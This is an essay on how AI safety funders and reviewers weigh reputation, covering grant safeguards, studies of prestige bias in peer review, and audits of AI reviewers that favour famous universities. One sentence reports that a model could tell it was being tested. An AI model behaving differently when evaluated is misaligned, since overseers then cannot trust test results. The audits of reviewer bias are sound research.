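A smaller trial gives funders another reason to look beyond a proposal's text. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to show how well AI-written proposals usually do, and the team had picked these two from 40. But if an applicant can get a middling proposal from a model, a competent proposal is no longer much evidence of the applicant's own ability.

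### Why funders want to know the applicant

Research plans can change, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often reshape proposals even before funding them. They need to know whether the applicant will notice that an experiment has failed and think of a better one. A former supervisor can tell them that and confirm that the applicant did the work listed on their CV.

References also save time, since a trusted colleague's opinion may take a few minutes to get, while an independent assessment of an unknown researcher could take days. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably distribute more than $30 million in their first year, which is about 17 grants of the average 2025 size. According to the same post, if the team hires one person fewer, that money usually sits unused for another year.

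Some projects could also do harm, for instance by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, so a funder may reasonably want to know how careful the applicant is. If many people can each approve a grant on their own, a harmful project can get funded when just one of them misjudges it. For example, if ten regrantors judge independently and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will fund it.

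People disagree about how much inside knowledge grantmakers need. The former SFF judge named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed so many more specialists to find worthwhile grants. SFF gives temporary judges a month or two to do the job, so either the job can't be very hard or SFF may be doing harm.

The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that a good organisation may lack money because it wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, because its extra work falls below the funder's bar, or because the grantmakers haven't had time to look at it again. In other cases, the grantmaker knew something unfavourable and wondered whether SFF's judges would have made the same decision with more time and context.

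Given this reply, other funders can infer little about the quality of someone's work from the lack of a Coefficient Giving grant, because Coefficient Giving may not have assessed them. Another commenter suggested telling SFF which explanation applied to each organisation. Sharing such facts would prevent misunderstandings, but if funders also shared their overall verdicts, they might start copying one another.

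### The case against closed networks

Grantmakers can use personal knowledge only to assess people whom someone in their network already knows. Relying on it also creates conflicts of interest, because the person best able to assess an applicant is often a former colleague or mentor, who may want the applicant to succeed. A critic of the hiring post observed that all four early-career grantmakers it cited as successful hires had attended Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to establish a bias in hiring, let alone in grants, but grantmakers from similar backgrounds may well know similar people.

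The money also comes from fewer independent sources than the number of funders suggests. Lightcone Commons gets its initial funding from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others, and three of these donors also support other funders in the table. Oliver Habryka, who announced Lightcone Commons, leads the team behind LessWrong. AISTOF makes some grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving has given money to BlueDot. None of this is improper, and funders with the same donors can still reach different decisions. But if an applicant has made a poor impression on a few people, those people's opinions may influence several funders.

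The risk that every funder rejects a good applicant is greatest when they all rely on the same referee. If three funders each have a 40 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant and judge independently, all three will do so about 6 percent of the time, but if they all follow one referee with the same error rate, the applicant has a 40 percent chance of getting nothing. A funder could reduce this risk by asking referees which other funders have consulted them, then getting a second opinion from someone else.

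Funders can misjudge the harm a grant might do even when they know the recipients well. One commenter said that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and argued that public reflection on what went wrong would do more good than hiring more talent.

### Safeguards for a small staff

At Coefficient Giving, grantmakers' time seems scarcer than money. LTFF and Manifund have little of either, and each has the equivalent of about one full-time worker. Safeguards therefore have to save grantmakers time or at least use very little of it.

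A first read without names would take funders almost no extra work if applicants anonymised their own applications. The form could collect names separately and ask them to describe their earlier results without identifying themselves. Evaluators would choose which 300-word summaries to pursue, then look at each applicant's record before deciding on a grant. In such a small field, some evaluators would still recognise the writer. Manifund would have to give up some of its openness, and the blind read would not affect renewals or recruited founders. For open calls, it is still the easiest protection to add, and the Beckman Foundation's results are encouraging.

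Scoring applications independently before discussion would keep a senior colleague's opinion from influencing everyone else's first judgement. The discussion is still worth keeping. When Baig and colleagues averaged partners' scores from before the discussion, agreement with other researchers was 57 percent, compared with 68 percent for strongly confident judgements made afterwards. Funders could record both sets of scores and each judge's confidence. A fund with one employee could exchange a few anonymous applications with another small fund each month.

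Small trial grants suit this field well because they give unknown applicants a track record. Suppose 40 unknown people apply and 10 of them would do strong work, but the funder can't tell which. It gives each applicant $20,000 for a two-month project, for a total of $800,000. From the results, the funder correctly identifies 8 of the strong researchers but also mistakes 6 other applicants for strong ones. Full grants of $150,000 for these 14 people cost another $2.1 million, so the funder spends about $360,000 per strong researcher it supports. Giving full grants to 14 of the original 40 at random would cost, on average, $600,000 per strong researcher.

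Someone has to read the 40 trial results, but they are better evidence than 40 proposals. The main drawback is that trials favour quick empirical projects and people who can leave a job for two months. A funder could let applicants spread the work over a longer period and accept a careful analysis of an open problem instead of an experiment.

**A lottery near the threshold** makes less sense when a funder has more money than it has time to spend, because it could fund all the close cases. It would do better to choose some of the applications it investigates at random. It could reserve one in ten investigations for a random pick from the applications that passed a basic check for relevance and risk. Unknown applicants would get a fair chance at a full assessment, and the funder would learn how many good projects its usual screening misses. LTFF and Manifund have less money, so an ordinary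 lottery among applicants they can't rank would be more useful to them.

**Published comparisons of predictions with results** would show whether personal knowledge is as useful as funders believe. Coefficient Giving says it has learned from watching what its grants achieved, but outsiders can't check those lessons if the information about grantees is private. A funder could record what it expects from each grant and how likely it thinks success is, then later publish totals that compare those predictions with the results without identifying anyone.

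Suppose a funder gave a 60 percent chance of success to each of 100 projects, 50 by well-known researchers and 50 by unknown ones. If 29 of the first group and 40 of the second succeeded, the funder would have underestimated the unknown applicants. People who don't know the grantees should judge the results, because otherwise the same reputations could influence both the prediction and the verdict.

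## Does deference to established researchers narrow the questions that get studied?

A funder that checks its predictions against results learns only about projects that somebody proposed, and researchers who expect gatekeepers to dismiss a question may never propose it. Studies of biomedicine provide fairly good evidence that eminent scientists discourage outsiders from entering their subfields. It is still unclear whether something similar has narrowed alignment research.

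### Why rejection records can miss the bias

A researcher often spends months on a question before any gatekeeper sees the result, so the safest choice is a question that senior people already consider important.

Gatekeepers' bias against unfamiliar topics can be hard to detect if researchers expect it and drop their ideas. In an invented example, 50 researchers have ideas on established topics and 50 have ideas on unfamiliar ones, and the two groups' ideas are equally good on average. Gatekeepers accept 40 percent of papers on established topics, but would accept only 20 percent of papers on unfamiliar ones if everyone wrote up their ideas. Knowing this, only the ten researchers with the strongest unfamiliar ideas write papers, and gatekeepers accept four of them. The acceptance rate is then 40 percent for both kinds of topic, so an audit of decisions finds no bias, even though 40 researchers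 have dropped their ideas.

The comments on ILIAD's 2025 call for papers include a small example of this kind of caution. Before submitting anything, a researcher asked whether the organisers would consider a paper applying game theory to complex systems, work on detecting agency in large social systems, or a taxonomy of definitions of "agent". The organisers welcomed all three, but if the researcher had assumed the answer was no, nobody would have known that these topics had been held back.

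### What happens after a star scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They mapped 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked, using software that matches papers by topic rather than by citations or co-authors. They compared those subfields with similar ones where the eminent scientist was still alive, excluding the eminent scientists' own papers.

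| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By all authors | 5% more (could be chance) |
| By the star's former collaborators | 21% fewer |
| By everyone else | 9% more |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter of biomedical papers | 3% fewer (could be chance) |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% | 38% more |

Most of the new activity came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. They worked on its mainstream questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. Only papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work became more common.

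Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure itself deterred outsiders. In line with this, papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, and by a statistically insignificant 4 percent after the deaths of the others. The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since in the five years before their deaths only three of the 452 sat on an NIH grant panel and another three edited a journal.

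The evidence for deterrence is indirect, because nobody asked the outsiders why they had stayed away. Counting panel members and editors also leaves out ordinary peer review, where a star could recommend rejecting outsiders' papers without holding either position. The star's collaborators may matter too, since outsiders entered more readily when few of them sat on grant panels, but this is only a correlation.

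The results also do not show that stars hold science back overall. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues add that gatekeeping may help a subfield in its early years by giving people shared assumptions and methods to build on. That argument could apply to alignment.

### How reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas

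Outsiders have more reason to stay away if reviewers penalise unusual ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers do this at an American medical school that had invited short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without seeing the applicants' names.

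A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals did worse. The team also fitted a straight line to the data, which put the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel. That estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores because the team had enough information only about applicants from the host university.

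Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may have had worse prospects. Either way, the evaluators could not see who had applied, so hiding names would not solve the problem for a newcomer with an unusual idea.

The evaluators also scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about one point lower than the most distant ones. This is the stronger of the two findings because assignment was random. The team suggests that specialists notice more flaws.

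Closeness through collaboration has the opposite effect from closeness in subject matter: it makes reviews more favorable. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge validity, not importance. They counted the co-authorship links between each reviewer and the nearest author. Among reviewers of the same manuscript, each step closer added about 0.11 points to the score on a four-point scale. Their model predicted that reviewers who had written a paper with one of the authors would recommend rejection 7.1 percent of the time, compared with 20.4 percent for reviewers at least three steps away.

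Some of these reviewers may have been helping friends, but Teplitskiy and colleagues think much of the effect comes from schools of thought, groups of researchers who share assumptions about which methods produce valid results. They think so because co-authors of an author's co-authors, who have much less to gain, were also more lenient than reviewers further away. They can't tell whether close reviewers were too kind or distant ones too harsh. Editors also chose the reviewers rather than assigning them at random. Closeness explained less than 1 percent of the variation in scores for the same manuscript.

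The two studies are compatible, because a specialist can spot more technical faults while accepting assumptions that an outsider would question. Somebody who starts a new line of research may face reviewers who question its assumptions and also miss more of its technical faults, since few potential reviewers share those assumptions.

### How ideas travel with people

Ideas from a prestigious department can spread further than ideas from other departments even if every reviewer is fair, because its graduates take those ideas to their next jobs. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) followed five research topics through the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that grant doctorates. Eighteen of these departments had trained half of the academics in the data.

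The team found 241 cases in which a department took up one of the topics. In 88 of them (37 percent), it did so by hiring someone who already worked on the topic, and 81 percent of those hires brought the topic from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Topics that arrive with new staff would mostly move down the ranking even if departments had no preference for prestigious ideas, because only about 9 to 14 percent of academics get jobs at more prestigious universities than the ones that trained them. For four of the topics, hiring accounted for more adoptions than chance would predict. The exception was deep learning, which may have been popular enough to spread without hiring.

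Morgan and colleagues then simulated how an idea would spread if each department that adopted it had a fixed chance of passing it along each hiring link, with better ideas given a higher chance. Strong ideas spread widely from most starting points, but weak ones spread much further if they began at a prestigious university. Letting ideas occasionally jump to unconnected departments, as they might through papers or conferences, helped the least prestigious universities only modestly.

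The simulation assumes that good ideas are equally likely to start anywhere. If leading departments produce better ones, some of their influence is deserved. The simulation also leaves out any extra credit people give an idea because of where it came from, which would increase the leading departments' advantage.

### How a community can settle on a wrong answer

The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes how researchers can abandon a good idea too early, even if they all reason well:

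1. Four medical researchers have different opinions about whether a new treatment is better than the old one. Each works on the treatment they think is more likely to be better.
2. The new treatment really is better, but only C and D believe in it enough to test it.
3. By bad luck, both experiments count slightly against it. Each result had a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment was better and a 60 percent chance if it was worse.
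4. The researchers update their beliefs using the results they have seen.

| Researcher | Initial belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If everyone shares their results, all four beliefs fall below 0.5 and nobody tests the new treatment again. Working on the old treatment reveals nothing about the new one, so they never discover the mistake. If C and D had kept their results to themselves, D would have run another experiment and might have corrected the mistake.

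Zollman simulated this process in small groups with different patterns of communication. Groups were most likely to find the better treatment when they formed a ring, with each person seeing only two neighbours' results. They did worse when one member of the ring was also connected to everybody, and worst when everyone saw everyone's results. But when fully connected groups did find the better treatment, they found it much faster. Researchers who expect very capable AI soon could reasonably accept some loss of reliability in exchange for speed.

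The model isn't really about fame, although the member connected to everybody looks like a famous researcher. Everyone gives each result the same weight, whoever produced it, and Zollman found that the total number of connections mattered more than how unequally they were distributed.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that the advantage of having fewer connections is fragile because it depends on the numerical values chosen for the model. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of later work, says there is no simple answer to whether more connections help people reach reliable beliefs. The original model helps show that a community can settle too early, but it is a poor reason to tell alignment researchers to communicate less.

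Another model in the survey is closer to deference. People take turns guessing whether a bag contains more red or blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and hears the earlier guesses, but doesn't learn what anyone else drew. Suppose the first person guesses red, which means they drew at least two red marbles. The second person draws two blue and one red. Together they have drawn either three of each colour or four red and two blue, so the second person guesses red too. Later people hear more and more guesses of red, although most of those guesses add little information.

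Newcomers are in a similar position if they can see which questions established researchers work on but not why those researchers rejected the alternatives. Publishing those reasons, including failed attempts and private doubts, would let newcomers judge the evidence instead of relying on how many established researchers work on each question.

Some deference may still be useful. Zollman reports that in models where people repeatedly average one another's opinions, groups are most accurate when their most reliable members have the most connections. Whether deference helps alignment research therefore depends on how closely researchers' influence matches their reliability.

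### Has this happened in alignment?

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues identify four main channels through which the field develops and passes on its ideas: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Career advice and prizes could affect the agenda especially early, because newcomers learn from them which problems matter before choosing one. But the study describes the community qualitatively, so it can't show how many people gave up other questions.

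Co-authorship data offer more systematic evidence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers more than 6,000 papers in AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field that focuses more on present-day harms. It finds that authors mostly collaborate within their own field and that the connections between the fields are fragile. The researchers used co-authorship instead of citations because writing a paper together is a clearer sign of engagement than citing one.

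They also excluded everyone with only one paper in the data, which left 4,564 authors, or 22 percent of the total. This made the network easier to analyse, but it probably removed many newcomers and people who had tried one of the fields briefly. The map doesn't show why the divide exists. Researchers may avoid the other field because their seniors look down on it, because nobody funds joint work, or because they are interested in different problems.

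Even the boundary of the field is open to dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research. It argues that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field. A gatekeeper could therefore judge that a project falls outside the field even though it fits the simple definition.

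The most specific complaint that alignment research has a narrow agenda comes from ILIAD's organisers, who want a better venue for conceptual work. They say research at machine learning conferences and industry laboratories leans heavily towards near-term concerns and ideas that researchers can test on existing models.

The organisers also acknowledge that the shift happened partly for good reasons, which is the best reply to their complaint. When much of the early conceptual work appeared, researchers had no highly capable models to study. Now they do, and experiments on those models can test theories and suggest new ones. A researcher who moves from abstract arguments to experiments may be responding to better evidence rather than to pressure from senior colleagues. Conceptual work can still be worth doing, particularly on future systems that nobody can test yet.

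### Three explanations for a narrow agenda

Prestige would narrow the research agenda if people avoided questions that established researchers ignore or dismiss. The biomedical evidence makes this plausible, but the effect could be weaker in alignment because a newcomer can post an unusual idea on LessWrong without an editor's approval. It could also be stronger, because the field is so small that a few people's opinions may reach almost everyone.

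Funding priorities could also narrow the questions that get studied, even if nobody cared about reputation. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the private money for AI safety that the topics it lists in a call for proposals could influence what many people work on. Companies may also steer the research they pay for. *The field factor*, a study of industry publishing across scientific fields, hypothesizes that a greater industry presence makes papers less likely to combine distant areas of knowledge but encourages a broader range of new combinations. Even if these hypotheses hold in general, they may not hold for alignment.

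**Honest agreement** would mean that researchers had considered the alternatives and found them less promising. The safety researchers in the *TASTE* experiment often disagreed about proposals, but this doesn't rule out honest agreement about which questions were worth asking, because most of their comparisons were between answers to the same question.

These explanations overlap. Funders take advice from established researchers, and a newcomer may sincerely believe in an agenda after hearing respected people recommend it. So asking researchers whether they agree with the field's priorities is not enough. Watching what happens when one influence changes and the others stay roughly the same would be more informative.

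| Event | If prestige is the main cause | If funding is the main cause | If honest agreement is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading researcher leaves the field for personal reasons | Outsiders bring in different questions | Little change | Little change |
| A new funder supports a neglected topic that leading researchers still dismiss | Few people move to it | Many people move to it | Few people move to it |
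| A better model makes a neglected question testable | People wait for leading researchers to take it up | People wait for money | People move to it quickly |

Real events rarely isolate a single cause. A departing researcher may take grants and staff along, and a better model may attract both money and famous researchers. With only a few hundred people in the field, one departure would also be weak evidence.

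An experiment could separate the effect of prestige from that of funding more clearly. A funder or training programme could invite people to propose projects and randomly vary the invitation. It would tell half of them that well-known alignment researchers would judge the proposals, and the other half that a panel of qualified people from neighbouring fields would. In a separate random split, it would give half a list of preferred topics and promise the other half equal consideration for any relevant question. Researchers who didn't know which invitation each person had received would then count how many proposals fell outside the usual agenda.

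If the choice of judges made the difference, that would point to deference. If removing the list did, stated funding priorities would be the better explanation. If neither mattered, honest agreement would become more likely, although people might have absorbed the field's priorities long before they were invited.

The experiment would need about 200 proposals under each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of unusual proposals from 10 to 20 percent. The same 400 proposals could test both changes, because each person would receive one version of each change. Four hundred proposals is a lot for a small funder, but MATS gets several times as many applicants in a single round. The organisers would have to ask for proposals early, before screening removed the applicants with the least familiar ideas.

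## How is unreviewed research judged, and can AI reviewers help?

A newcomer with an unusual idea can skip formal review and put the work online, as AI laboratories do with many of their reports. Readers must then decide which papers to read and which to believe. Author names strongly influence what people read, and the large number of AI-written papers gives readers more reason to rely on those names. AI reviewers could help by checking work that nobody else has time for, but the models tested so far also favour famous institutions when they are shown who wrote a paper.

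### What readers have instead of a referee's report

Readers of an unreviewed paper can consider who published it, what critics have written about it, whether the code and data are available, and whether anyone has repeated the result.

Readers have some reason to trust research from a large laboratory, because its staff can check one another's experiments and a public mistake would embarrass it. But the laboratory also chooses which results to release, and it benefits from results that make its products look safe. Readers can't tell from the laboratory's name alone which of these pressures was stronger.

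Code and data allow a more direct check. Suppose a lab reports that a new training method cut the share of test conversations in which its model lied from 20 percent to 5 percent. An outsider with the transcripts can check whether the lab counted lies sensibly, and one with the code can try the method on a public model. Only someone with access to the lab's model can test how it behaves in new conversations.

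Even access may not settle the matter if the model can tell that it is being tested, as Apollo Research found with Claude 4.6.

Public criticism helps only if people read the report carefully enough to find its mistakes. Suppose half of all reports have a serious flaw, each careful reader has a 30 percent chance of finding it, and nobody criticises a sound report.

| Careful readers | Chance that they all miss a flaw | Chance that a report without criticism is sound |
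|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 59% |
| 3 | 34% | 74% |
| 10 | 3% | 97% |

A lack of criticism is good evidence that research is sound if many experts have studied it, but it means nothing if nobody has read it. A famous laboratory's name can indirectly make a report more trustworthy by attracting readers who would notice its errors. This benefit shrinks if those readers trust the laboratory too much to check its work carefully.

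### What happens when an announcement leaves out the names

Some of the best evidence on how authors' names affect the attention their work gets comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that develops technical standards for the internet. Its process resembles an alignment forum more than a journal. Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet Draft, on its public server. The IETF announces the draft by email, and members discuss it on mailing lists. A draft expires after six months unless its authors revise it or the IETF publishes it.

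Between 2000 and 2003, some of these emails replaced authors' names with "et al.". Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, explain that clerical staff did this when they were busy, usually just before a meeting. The omission could not change the quality of the submitted draft, which still listed every author on its front page, so it mainly affected people who were deciding whether to open the draft.

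The researchers compared drafts by people who had chaired an IETF working group, a role similar to a journal editor's, with drafts by everyone else. Drafts submitted in the rush before a meeting might be published less often for other reasons, such as hasty writing. To account for this, the researchers measured how much the publication rate dropped for drafts by people who had never been chairs, and subtracted that from the drop for drafts by people who had. They estimated the following chances of publication with their simplest model.

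| | Names in the email | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Draft with a chair among its authors | 15.5% | 3.9% |
| Draft without a chair | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Chair's advantage | 10 points | 3.4 points |

About two-thirds of the chairs' advantage disappeared when the email hid their names. *Status, Quality, and Attention*, the study's 2011 journal version, reports up to three-quarters.

The estimate is based on only 127 drafts that hid a chair's name. The IETF published 3.9 percent of them, or about five. If hiding a chair's name had mattered no more than hiding anyone else's, it would have published about 13. The direction of the effect is more believable than its exact size.

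Attention seems to explain at least part of the effect. Members discussed a chair's draft on fewer mailing lists when the email left out the chair's name. These drafts also got fewer replies, but that could be chance. Simcoe and Waguespack suggest that a little early discussion helps authors develop an idea. If so, a draft with a famous author may really be better by the time the IETF publishes it, partly because the name attracted useful comments.

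Hiding names made no measurable difference to drafts that IETF working groups had taken on, often after asking for them. The IETF published 47 percent of these drafts and 7 percent of others, and members had good reason to read them whoever wrote them. A guaranteed careful reader might therefore help an unknown alignment researcher more than anonymity would.

Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively conclude that names gave IETF members useful information about quality, so relying on them was not necessarily a mistake. When they considered chairmanship and past publications together, only past publications had a clear effect as a signal, so members may have been responding to a record of useful work. If chairs' drafts had faced a lower standard, the published ones should have been worse than other people's. Later IETF documents cited chairs' drafts more, although deference could explain that. Patent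 citations showed no clear difference, and the results for academic papers were inconclusive.

### Why cheap papers make names more valuable

Writing a polished paper used to take some effort, which discouraged people with little to report. AI tools have removed much of that effort, so readers rely more on authors' names.

In a hypothetical field, known authors write 100 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, and so do unknown authors. A reader who skims them all approves 80 of the sound papers and 20 of the unsound ones from each group. Since 80 percent of the approved papers in both groups are sound, knowing who wrote an approved paper doesn't help the reader judge it. A few unknown people then use AI to produce another 300 unsound papers, polished enough that the reader approves 180 of them. Now only 80 of the 280 approved papers by unknown authors are sound, or 29 percent. The honest unknown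 authors' papers are as good as before, but a hurried reader has a strong reason to skip them.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other authors can wait days or weeks as a result.

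arXiv's requirement that newcomers find an established author to endorse them makes personal connections more important. Until January 2026, an academic email address was enough. In mathematics, *Math Endorsement* explains that authors can get automatic endorsement if they have both an institutional email address and a claim to a paper that a co-author has already submitted. An independent researcher with no co-authors has neither.

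arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the subject area, but not to verify that it is correct, so endorsement is not peer review. Monperrus, who receives more endorsement requests because of generative AI, first asks for a verified LinkedIn profile. This is a reasonable way to confirm that a real person is asking, but it doesn't show whether the research is sound.

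Another arXiv rule depends on a paper's text, regardless of the author's reputation or connections. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv can suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Someone who removes these obvious signs can still submit a worthless paper, and research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that arXiv may find the rule impossible to enforce at scale.

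Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Moderators previously used their own judgment to decide when to limit a submitter, so the fixed limit leaves less room for an author's reputation to influence the decision.

The limit still favours teams. telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Five colleagues could submit ten joint papers a month, while a lone researcher could submit only two. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit and that the pace of publication now depends on how much time volunteers have. Few alignment researchers write more than two good papers a month, but the objection will become more serious if AI tools let one person run many sound experiments.

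### Do AI reviewers favour famous institutions?

If readers rely on names because they lack time, an AI system that reads every paper could give unknown authors a better chance. Two audits tested AI reviewers for prestige bias by changing only the author's details.

*Prestige over merit* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers randomly combined 40 invented authors with four real universities. These were Harvard, Stanford, and a much less prestigious university in the same state as each. The model played both an editor and a specialist reviewer, and judged every combination 50 times. The researchers also ran a version with no author details, which brought the total to 402,500 responses.

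Papers from the less prestigious universities received quality scores about 1 percent lower from the simulated editor and 0.6 percent lower from the simulated reviewer. The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2 percent of them, compared with 6.7 percent of papers from Harvard and Stanford. The effect on the editor's scores appeared in all three broad fields and remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, but the evidence for the difference in rejections is weak.

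Naming any author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with the anonymous version. Human reviewers in the economics and ecology trials were also harsher on anonymous papers. Women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford.

These effects are small, but the test probably understates how large they could be for ordinary submissions. The journal had already published all ten papers, so few were close to rejection, and a slight preference matters most for borderline papers.

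In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) used material closer to alignment research. They asked nine AI models to rate 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of which had been rejected. They varied the university affiliation on each paper, using eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, and compared the ratings in pairs. The table gives results for five of the models on papers that ICLR had accepted.

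| Model | Higher-ranked university got the better rating | Lower-ranked university got the better rating | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

All nine models favoured the higher-ranked universities, although most comparisons were ties. Some reviews gave the university as a reason. One noted that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon, "so that's a good sign", and another, by Gemini, treated a Nigerian university as a warning about limited resources.

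The researchers also looked for preferences too small to change the final rating. A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating. If it gives a 6 a probability of 60 percent and a 7 a probability of 40 percent, the average rating is 6.4. Changing the university might shift these to 55 and 45 percent, raising the average to 6.45, but the most likely rating is still 6. Based on these averages, Ministral 8B preferred the higher-ranked university in 68.6 percent of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6 percent. A difference of one hundredth of a point counts as a preference, so these figures show the direction of the preference but not its size.

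The researchers also report that QwQ 32B favoured accepting 21.4 percent of the rejected papers when they carried a higher-ranked university's name and 17.5 percent when they carried a lower-ranked one. It rejected 3.2 percent of the accepted papers with the higher-ranked name and 7.9 percent with the lower-ranked one. Differences of 4 or 5 percentage points would matter a great deal to a conference that let the model decide which papers to accept.

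Saying that the author had 100 papers at top venues instead of none also raised a paper's rating in roughly 20 to 50 percent of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely lowered it. Giving some weight to past work may be reasonable, but a publication count doesn't show whether the earlier results held up.

Neither audit had people review the same papers under the same conditions, so they can't show whether AI reviewers are more or less biased than human ones. Both also used models much weaker than the best available at the end of 2026. Newer models could have less prestige bias, or could be better at inferring status from small clues. Before adopting a model, a conference or journal can test this by submitting the same papers under different author names. Unlike a human reviewer, the model can judge a paper hundreds of times without remembering it.

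### Hiding the name from an AI reviewer

Telling a model to ignore the author's identity is unlikely to be enough. *Prestige over merit* cites evidence that fairness instructions often produce only superficial or unstable improvements. Removing the name is more reliable, because the organisers control what the model receives. They can delete the author list, affiliations and acknowledgements, and keep a copy of the input as proof. They have less control over what a human reviewer sees, because the reviewer may already have read the preprint or may search for it.

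A model can still recognise a paper. GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers in the audit, although it had no internet access and the journal had published them after its training data ended. That data had apparently included earlier drafts and press coverage. The researchers reworded the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the authors.

Web search can also reveal who wrote a paper, because a reviewing system that searches for related work may find the same paper on arXiv with the authors' names. The organisers could prevent this by giving the system a fixed collection of earlier papers, or by removing the submission and its preprint from the search results. A fixed collection would make it harder for the system to find very recent work.

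Reviewers could still identify the source of some anonymized alignment papers. If a paper describes experiments on an unreleased model, the reviewer can guess that the company that built the model wrote the paper. Removing the model's name helps a little, but details about the amount of computing power or the training may be just as revealing, and reviewers need some of those details to judge the work.

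Organisers can measure how much identifying information remains in an anonymised paper by asking a separate copy of the model to guess the author. If it often guesses correctly, they should change the remaining clues and see whether the reviewing model gives a different review. A correct guess alone doesn't prove bias, because the model may identify an author without reviewing the paper more favourably.

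### A trial on 22,977 papers

A large conference has now tried AI reviewing on real submissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that entered full review. The system worked as follows:

1. It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages.
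2. It could run computer code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
3. It wrote a review, criticised its own draft and revised it.
4. An automated check looked for problems, and a person inspected its judgements for concerns such as reviews that revealed an author's identity.

The AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. The organisers labelled them clearly and provided them alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews included no score or recommendation, so they could influence a decision only if people found them convincing.

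The conference used double-blind review, but the system's web search could in principle have led it to a preprint showing the authors' names. The organisers told the system to cite only published work from relevant venues. Their final check could catch a review that named an author, but not one that was influenced by the name without mentioning it. The pilot did not test for prestige bias.

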